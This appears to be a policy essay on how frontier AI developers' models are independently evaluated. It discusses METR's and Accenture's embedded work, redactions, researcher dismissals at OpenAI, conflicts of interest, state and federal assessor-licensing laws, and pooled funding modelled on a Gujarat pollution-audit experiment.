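Later that month Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work directly, citing its importance and urgency, but said that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

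Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this potential conflict of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites a notorious example of such a conflict, in which the accounting firm Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, which also paid it millions in consulting fees. There is no evidence of anything similar at Accenture, but a critical report could cost the firm its other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract.

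METR's arrangement with Anthropic avoids that problem. By the end of October, Anthropic had announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except in categories where it sees a high risk of leaks, such as model architectures. CNBC reports that METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation.

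OpenAI took longer to sign contracts, and on 9 October it said it was still finalising them with outside assessors. That month it also disclosed that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

Both companies had started within two months, but neither had let evaluators control what they publish. thezvi's complaint about incomplete access suggests that "embedded" can describe quite different arrangements.

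### METR's November review of Anthropic

METR's review of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is the best example so far of what deep access can produce. The review began before the September promises, and Anthropic treats it as separate. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing and the performance of unreleased models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* confirms that METR took no compensation.

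METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It estimated that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but it was very unsure of that number.

Access to unreleased models changed the result. Anthropic's published report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and data from newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. METR also made its own judgement of the company's evidence. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

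The public received much less than METR saw. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence that had been most useful for the conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. Other experts would want to check that conclusion, because METR said it was not confident in it and had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times.

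Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had "complete independence" in forming its conclusions, and he accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

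That is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from a government tester that already handles secrets. Outsiders also can't tell which redactions prevent harm and which protect Anthropic's lead, because a single redaction would often do both.

The review does not clearly show whether METR would publish something a developer disliked, because Anthropic made its stock market debut two weeks later and investors may have welcomed the news that its research had doubled in speed. A comment by METR's Ajeya Cotra is better evidence of independence. She wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish had said only that the company would report in the coming weeks on where it stood against that policy.

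### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked the dismissals to their contact with evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's August inquiry. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual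 property.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company adds that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to that person to disappear.

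AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not been more specific in public. Outsiders therefore can't settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to evaluators can still tell them too much.

The dismissals could harm evaluations whichever side is right. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth in August and praised their openness. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders. Employees who don't know what the rules allow will probably say as little as possible.

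The researchers urged OpenAI in their letter not to use their dismissal as a "pretext" for abandoning outside auditors, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and its pilot with METR and Redwood is some evidence that it was sincere. A rule like Anthropic's, under which employees share everything outside a few listed categories, would help more than a general assurance because an employee accused of saying too much could point to the list.

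### What remains when an evaluator refuses fees

An evaluator can depend on a developer for money, access and future work. The terms of recent projects show how these dependencies combine.

| Project | What the developer paid | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's inquiry at OpenAI | About $400,000 in credits, no fee | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
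| METR's review of Anthropic | No fee | 11 weeks of internal data and interviews | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | No fee to METR | Assessment of safety systems | OpenAI redacted some findings |
| Accenture's work at Anthropic | Direct payment | Employee-like | No common standard for reporting |

METR avoids most financial dependence on developers by refusing fees. It could avoid the rest by paying for its own tokens, at least for projects the size of the August inquiry.

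METR still depends on developers for access. There are only about five large developers, so if one shut METR out, METR could not find another to replace it.

Evaluators that charge no fees can still depend on developers for future work. METR needs developers to invite it back, and its employees could later seek jobs at the companies they assess, which are also the most likely to hire them. Koivula and Tlaie compare such moves to those of regulators who join companies they once oversaw. They add that evaluators recruited from AI companies may still hold shares that they can't yet sell.

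Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. METR disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers. A ban on all such ties would leave few people able to do the work.

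Donations can also create a bias, perhaps in the opposite direction. METR's mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and donors who share that worry might prefer alarming findings. The November review is somewhat reassuring. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, so it does not seem to have set out to reach that result.

### What happened when a rating agency began charging issuers

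Bond ratings provide an unusually good test of how payment affects an assessor's judgement. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They once charged the investors who used the ratings, but in the 1970s they began charging issuers, the companies whose bonds they rate. Moody's changed first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because it could expect higher fees or the bonds were of lower credit quality.

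A general change in S&P's standards would not easily explain that pattern. The comparison is strong evidence that an assessor's judgement can shift when the party it judges starts paying it, even if nobody commits fraud. It does not prove that the higher ratings were wrong, because S&P might have been too harsh before.

The finding applies most directly to Accenture, because Anthropic pays it. An AI evaluator could well face more pressure to be lenient than a rating agency, which has many other issuers if one leaves. Its leniency would also be harder to detect. Researchers can compare a rating across agencies because it is a single grade, but an AI evaluator might soften a sentence or leave out a difficult test.

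The study is only an analogy for METR, which does not charge the companies it assesses. A similar comparison in AI would need a paid and an unpaid evaluator to examine the same model. Anthropic has invited both kinds of evaluator into the company, so it could ask Accenture and METR to answer some of the same questions separately and publish both answers.

### Reputation, disclosure and better contracts

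Evaluators have a strong reason to protect their reputations. A developer gains little from a favourable report that nobody believes, and METR's donors would have no reason to support it if it went easy on companies. But S&P also had a reputation to protect, and its ratings still rose. Reputation is a stronger check when mistakes come to light. A rating agency is embarrassed when a bond it rated highly defaults, but a danger that an AI evaluator missed may never be traced back to the evaluation.

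Disclosures such as METR's footnote about its judgement calls and SecureBio's statement about its short time with Astra help readers decide how much to trust a report. But neither disclosure gave the evaluator more time or freedom, and a reader who learns that Anthropic removed key evidence still can't see that evidence. Disclosure would do more if a regulator or a large customer refused to rely on evaluations carried out under poor conditions.

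A contract can reduce the developer's influence by fixing the fee, the number of models and the testing time in advance, and by preventing the developer from cancelling over a bad result. Drug companies already accept a similar rule for the FDA's application fee. The contract would also need to penalize the developer for giving the evaluator less time than agreed, as SecureBio experienced. The evaluator would still want to please the developer as renewal approached. A ban on reappointment would remove that incentive, but with so few qualified evaluators, developers would soon run out of new ones.

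Stronger publication rights would help evaluators such as METR the most, because they already refuse fees. A contract could list the kinds of information a developer may remove and let an independent person settle disputes. It could also let the evaluator give the complete report to a government body such as AISI. That would largely answer McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap, provided the government kept the report secure. Officials could then tell the public whether the withheld evidence supported the conclusions.

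Developers have little reason to offer such terms while they can choose who evaluates them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who wants governments to license evaluators, told CNBC that without public oversight, evaluators could come to rely on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in their favour.

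## Licensed private assessors in California, Illinois and Congress

A government that licenses private evaluators can check their independence and stop those that do poor work. California and Illinois passed laws on private AI assessors in 2026, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal licence. All three let the developer choose its assessor, and none requires an assessor to test each model before release.

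### California's optional assessors

SB 813 and AB 1405 became law in California on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", private assessors with proven expertise in judging the risks of AI models. According to the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider applicants' technical staff and independence from the companies they assess. Assessors may charge those companies "reasonable market rates" but can't accept payment that depends on the result.

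No developer has to hire one of these assessors, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the scheme voluntary. Earlier versions gave developers an incentive to take part. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. Under the enacted version, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case.

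Legislators also dropped a power to charge assessors fees and a planned standards commission, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described in its analysis. The enacted text doesn't replace the fees with another source of money.

Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may conduct "covered" AI audits from 1 January 2029. SB 813 defines these as checks on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors will pay a yearly fee into a fund, which the agency can spend only after the legislature appropriates it.

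The fee could become a barrier for small evaluators. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analysed an earlier version of the bill, estimated that the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered all of that and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000, which would be a much greater burden for a small nonprofit than for a large accounting firm. Licensed accountants are also exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions.

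An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The summary of the enacted version mentions only a ban that applies while the auditor is taking part in the audit.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law goes further than similar laws in California and New York by requiring a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies covered.

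The audits check the company's practices, although the newspaper describes them as inspections of AI systems. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these and related duties.

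An auditor could therefore approve a company whose models had received very little outside testing. If the company's framework promised outside evaluation but set no minimum time, the company could comply by giving an evaluator four business days with a model, the time SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment may not depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Auditors must be technically competent but don't need a licence, so the state has no licensing to fund. From January 2027, large developers will pay a separate fee when they file a yearly statement identifying themselves and their owners. The audits begin a year later.

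### Two kinds of review in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill, combines a yearly audit like Illinois's with a deeper assessment of the biggest developers. According to *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the sponsors took the idea of independent audits from Illinois and expanded it in their June draft.

The yearly auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. A licensed assessor would also judge whether the framework, and how the company applied it, were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework should therefore pass the audit but fail the assessment. The assessment also covers models the company uses only internally, which a test tied to public release would miss.

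| | California | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be assessed | Nobody | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue last year | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
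| How often | When a developer wants it | Yearly | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who chooses the assessor | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, since the bill names no other source |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Independence from the company, no pay tied to results | No financial interest either way, no pay tied to results | As in Illinois | Mostly left to later regulations |
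| Money for licensing | Registration fees under AB 1405, no stated source under SB 813 | No licence required | No licence required | No fee or appropriation |
| Start | Criteria due by January 2028, registration compulsory from January 2029 | January 2028 | One year after the Act becomes law | One year after the first licence for an assessor with capacity |

In Illinois and under the federal bill, a frontier developer is one that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework. The federal bill charges large developers a registration fee meant only to cover the cost of registering them.

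The licensed assessor would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor how it planned to fix any problems, and the assessor would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a redacted copy.

These reports are due on a fixed schedule, so a developer could launch a model just after one report and sell it for almost six months before the next. As a partial safeguard, an assessor would have to report within seven days if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for instance because a new model had unexpected capabilities. Assessors would have a right to use the developer's systems and could run their own tests, though the bill doesn't require any. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official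 who would issue the licences, could add model tests to the minimum requirements.

The right of access is a large improvement on the terms that evaluators such as METR now have to negotiate. A developer that withheld records, staff or systems could be fined up to $1 million a day, and the assessor would have to describe any serious limits on its work in its report.

A licensed assessor could not stop a release itself, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days and then, after a formal finding, for renewable periods of up to 90 days.

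The bill would also stop states from requiring new audits of developers for catastrophic risks. That would probably end Illinois's audits, but California's laws might survive because they mainly regulate assessors.

### How many assessors the laws would need

There seems to be no official count of the developers above these thresholds. The five with CAISI agreements are the most likely members of the top federal group, and a few others, such as Meta and Amazon, might bring it to eight. The other ranges in the table are rougher guesses.

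| Duty | Developers covered (guess) | Reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | 5 to 8 | 10 to 16 |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| Illinois audit | 6 to 12 | 6 to 12 |

The Illinois and federal audits should not be added together, since the federal bill would probably replace the state's.

Accounting and consulting firms could probably supply enough compliance auditors, because they already check whether companies follow their own procedures and could hire or subcontract the technical experts the laws call for. Judging whether a company's protections against a cyberattack or an engineered virus are adequate is harder, and few people can do it.

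METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If every licensed assessment took as long, five to eight developers with two reports each a year would need 110 to 176 weeks of a team's time. Three or four teams working 48 weeks a year could do this if they were always busy. Keeping 40% of their time free for unexpected problems would raise the number to about four to six. These rough figures are probably low, because METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, while a licensed assessor would have to cover all of a company's catastrophic risks.

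Half a dozen teams may be hard to find, even among the few dozen evaluators that Andrew Freedman estimates exist worldwide. Many evaluators specialise in one kind of risk, and only a handful of small groups have done this sort of work inside the largest developers. The federal licence would also require evaluators to show their independence from the AI industry. Depending on how strictly the Under Secretary applied this requirement, it could exclude firms that sell AI companies other services, or even evaluators that accept free computing.

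The bill lets a licensed assessor subcontract part of the work. A general assessor could hire SecureBio for biological risks, for example, instead of building its own team of virologists. The subcontractor would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules, and the assessor would remain responsible for the whole report.

Finding organisations to license could be easier than finding experts to staff them. CAISI, AISI, the EU's AI Office and the developers are all trying to hire from the same small group. If a new licensed firm recruited ten people from METR, there would be one more assessor but hardly any more capacity. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) similarly says that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

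### Whether a few firms could become a bottleneck

If only two or three firms got licences, they could charge high prices and leave some developers without an assessor. Companies had already objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The start date makes this worry more serious. Duties begin for every very large developer one year after the government first licenses an assessor "with capacity to accept an engagement", even if that assessor has room for only one client. A developer that couldn't find an assessor in time could be fined up to $1 million a day, and the bill provides no extension for a shortage. An assessor with the last free place could therefore charge a great deal.

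The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence, so the assessments might never begin. It also provides no money for reviewing applications. An administration that disliked the requirement could leave the licensing office short of staff, much as it could deprive CAISI of resources under OpenAI's plan for mandatory testing.

Developers don't need a finished assessment to launch a model, so a shortage of assessors would not directly delay releases. Each developer would also hire an assessor for continuing work, so developers would not queue for each test as they do in the worked example. They would wait mostly at the start, when all of them were looking for an assessor. Later, an overworked assessor would be more likely to do shallow work than to keep a client waiting, because its reports have a deadline.

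Even an expensive assessment would be a small part of AI spending for the companies required to get one. The bill requires a licensed assessment only from companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, an average of $3.3 billion a year. A $10 million assessment would be 0.3% of that yearly average. It would be 3% for a company that only just qualified for the yearly audit, with average yearly spending of $333 million.

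These size thresholds are the bill's main protection against a bottleneck. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says they let smaller companies build products instead of dealing with red tape. They also leave licensed assessors with only a few clients. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, and a change would take at least 180 days to take effect.

The thresholds leave a safety gap, though. A start-up that had spent billions on training but sold almost nothing would be exempt from the federal reviews and Illinois's audit, however capable its model. It would still have to publish a report when it released the model.

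The bill's other protection is a yearly study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO would count the licensed assessors, compare their capacity with demand, look for barriers to new firms, and judge how independent the assessors were from the AI industry. It would then recommend to Congress what to change.

The first study should arrive early enough to be useful. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the first suitable assessor got its licence that December. The GAO's report would be due by 1 March 2028, nine months before developers had to hire licensed assessors. Congress would then know if only one firm was ready, but the GAO would have almost no finished work by assessors to use in judging their independence.

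But a study wouldn't add assessors or suspend fines, so Congress would have to act on the warning. A better rule would start the assessment duty only when assessors had enough capacity for every covered developer, or give a developer a short extension if it could show that every licensed firm had turned it away. Either version should set a final date for the duty to apply, so that nobody could avoid assessment by keeping the market small.

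### Whether developers would choose the most lenient firm

Fathom, the nonprofit that Freedman heads, praises the bill for licensing competing assessors and letting them improve their methods. Fathom has an interest in this approach, since the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the source of California's bill. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation also supports the federal bill, because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law and so can adapt as AI changes.

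More firms would lower prices if they brought in new experts, and developers could go elsewhere if one assessor was fully booked. But developers could also use that choice to find an assessor that asked fewer questions. Bond issuers had a choice of rating agencies too, and S&P's ratings rose once it began charging issuers.

The risk of leniency would grow as the shortage of assessors ended, because competition among assessors would shift bargaining power to their clients. While assessors are scarce, a strict one that loses a client can soon find another. Once they are plentiful, there would still be only five to eight large clients, and an assessor that lost one might not replace it for years.

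The bill deters leniency mainly through the threat of losing a licence, which works best on assessors with several clients. Suppose an assessor earns $10 million a year from each of four developers, one of which will leave if it gets a harsh report. Leniency saves $10 million, but if the government finds out and revokes the licence, the assessor loses $40 million. Being lenient then pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. An assessor whose only client is the one threatening to leave has much less to fear, because it would lose the same $10 million by being strict as by losing its licence. If a few clients were divided among many small assessors, most of the assessors would be in that position.

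Revocation also has to be practical. If three firms assessed eight developers, revoking one firm's license would leave two or three developers looking for a new assessor at once, and officials might hesitate to do it. There should therefore be enough assessors for the market to survive a revocation, but few enough for each to have more than one client. With so few developers, that might mean only three or four firms.

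The FRONTIER Act has several rules that would make leniency riskier:

- The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding that models the assessor had verified fell short on catastrophic risk. The assessor could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.
- The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier one. The bill doesn't require a different firm to do it, but an official who suspected leniency would presumably want one.
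- Assessors would have to get their methods approved before receiving a licence and could lose it if they seriously departed from them. This would make it harder to drop a difficult test for a valued client.
- Officials could see the unredacted report and challenge excessive redactions in the public version.

Extra assessments are probably the most useful of these, because officials could discover that an assessor had been careless without waiting for a disaster. But the bill doesn't fund the staff who would decide when to order one. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so the choice of whom to investigate could also become political.

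The bill sets few conflict-of-interest rules for licensed assessors. It bans result-based pay for the yearly auditors but leaves the rules for licensed assessors to the Under Secretary. It doesn't stop a developer from replacing an assessor after an unfavorable report, or require a developer to change assessors after a set number of years. It also doesn't let a third party assign assessors, which would remove the developer's choice.

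The bill also protects a licensed assessor from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection should add capacity by attracting firms that would otherwise worry about ruinous claims, but it also removes a reason to be careful. The bill's fines for breaking the assessment rules apply only to developers, so a licensed assessor's main risk would be losing its licence.

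The state laws are weaker on this point. California's agency must set up procedures for suspending or removing assessors that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their findings, and assessors will have to report funding changes that affect their independence. But a company that wants an easy assessment can choose a more lenient firm or not be assessed at all. In Illinois, anyone competent can do the audits, which makes a bottleneck unlikely, but the audit rule creates no licence that officials could revoke. The ban on result-based pay helps only a little, because a developer can pay an auditor's full fee this year and hire a different auditor next year.

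### Private assessors or a government review

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four other sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two House committees, with no further action by early September. Trahan is still revising the bill, which, like H.R. 9363, will lapse in early January unless it becomes law first.

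Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers government review because he thinks private evaluators lack capacity and security clearances. The lack of clearances is an obstacle to testing models, but an assessor can judge a company's procedures without classified information. Capacity is a weaker argument for government review, since the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is also short of staff.

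The two approaches could work together. Gottheimer's bill would have the government examine the models, while a licensed assessor would examine the company's practices several times between major releases. Government testers could also reveal which private assessors had missed something.

Congress would have to write any government review law to fit with the FRONTIER Act. The Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to the section on those orders. If the review law omitted that reference, testers could find such a risk but would have to rely on the Commerce Secretary to stop the release.

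## Paying testers from a common pool

The laws in California and Illinois and the proposed FRONTIER Act all let a developer choose and pay its own assessor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both of her state's laws, has pointed out that this can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A common pool could remove much of that conflict if a third party both chose and paid the evaluators. The best evidence for this comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India.

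### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to get a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year for about a day each. They measure pollution in the air and water and report to the factory and the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said the audits were unreliable, even though the rules included serious safeguards. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate from the regulator every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, a limit the FRONTIER Act lacks, and the regulator could decertify a firm for false reports.

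A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but factories paid an average of 24,000, and some reports reportedly sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit, according to the team's report to its funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013).

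The experiment covered 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which required each factory to use a randomly assigned auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

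Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and the new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. The change was easy to see in readings of suspended particles, an important air pollutant. Auditors who want to please a factory without attracting attention tend to report a figure just under the limit.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
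|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Assigned auditor, paid from the pool | 39% | 14% |

The new rules didn't end false reporting, as the second row shows, but they did change how audit firms behaved. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the factories where the pool paid them. So better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result.

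The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to factories under the old rules, mainly because the dirtiest factories discharged cleaner water. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated overall reduction depends partly on a few very high readings at factories under the old rules. It shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, although they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

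Random assignment, pooled pay and repeat checks began together, so nobody can tell how much pooled pay contributed. The researchers doubt it would have worked alone, because a factory that could still choose its auditor would have kept looking for a lenient one. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy a year later, the pollution they reported at these factories rose sharply. This suggests that accuracy pay helped too, but the researchers had no randomly chosen comparison group without it.

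The experiment is thus good evidence for a package in which the audited company neither chooses nor pays its auditor and somebody checks the auditor's work. It also suggests that licensing alone may not keep auditors independent, since most of Gujarat's auditors had reason to please the factories even though they were certified and could lose their certificates.

### Repeat checks and penalties in AI testing

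Similar repeat checks seem feasible for automated tests of AI models. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first evaluator's tests on the same saved version of the model. The developer would have to keep that version available, along with any variant without safeguards that the first evaluator used.

Pay for accuracy would be harder to copy in AI testing. Two careful technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two experts who each spend a day questioning a model may find different problems. Even automated tests can disagree, because a second evaluator may miss a capability that rarely appears. Cutting the first evaluator's pay for the mismatch would punish it for a correct and important finding. It would be safer to use the repeat checks to look for skipped tests, invented results and a pattern of lenient scores.

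Honest reports made a difference in Gujarat partly because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once. But when the researchers only increased government inspections in a related experiment, from about two a year to four, preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. They thought this was because any penalty was still several steps away from an inspection.

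Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology has said that outside AI testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Pooled payment could make testers' reports more honest, but customers, courts or regulators would still have to act on them.

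### A clearinghouse for AI evaluations

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a common pool to fund AI evaluators on 28 September 2026. A federal clearinghouse would collect fees from developers that chose to take part and use the money to support private evaluators and help new ones enter the market. Evaluators would need accreditation based on minimum standards. The clearinghouse would assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary, and the government would directly oversee the audit firms.

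One day later, President Trump and six technology companies announced their voluntary accord, which encourages developers to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord did not specify how to fund these auditors and evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". The clearinghouse would give them one that did not depend on winning over each developer.

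Koivula and Tlaie, who proposed a pooled fund in 2025, want assessors to qualify by having strong internal security and a record of finding flaws in AI systems through simulated attacks. A list of approved methods would change with the technology. They also want an independent manager for the fund, partly because rivals that pool their money could face antitrust concerns. The Meridian Institute was initially the independent manager of an earlier pool, the AI Safety Fund.

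The main weakness of the clearinghouse is that developers could stay out. A developer that expected a bad report could keep hiring its own evaluator, and one that had joined could threaten to leave. If five large developers paid equal shares, losing one would cut the pool's income by a fifth. The clearinghouse would then have some of the same reasons to be lenient that evaluators have now. In Gujarat, factories under the new rules could not choose their auditors, and even so about 30% of them filed no audit report each year.

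A compulsory fee would solve this problem more reliably than a voluntary one, but the government could still make membership more attractive without new legislation. OpenAI wants federal agencies to use only frontier models with a recognised safety evaluation. If agencies adopted that rule, they could recognise only evaluations arranged by the clearinghouse. But a certificate that helps a company sell its model must also be reliable evidence that the model is safe. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

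Assigning evaluators would also be more complicated than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked on the factories in the first year and most could measure the same few pollutants. A virology group can't replace a cybersecurity group, so the clearinghouse would need a separate draw for each speciality, and some draws might have only two or three qualified entrants. Even a draw between two evaluators would be useful, because the developer could not dismiss the one it got.

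Random assignment would also protect developers. Garcia and Siegel Singh worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which is one reason they want private evaluators to do the testing. But an administration that can influence an agency might also influence a federal clearinghouse. If officials chose the evaluators, they could send the harshest ones to a company the White House disliked, and a public draw would make that much harder.

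### How the United States pays for audit inspections

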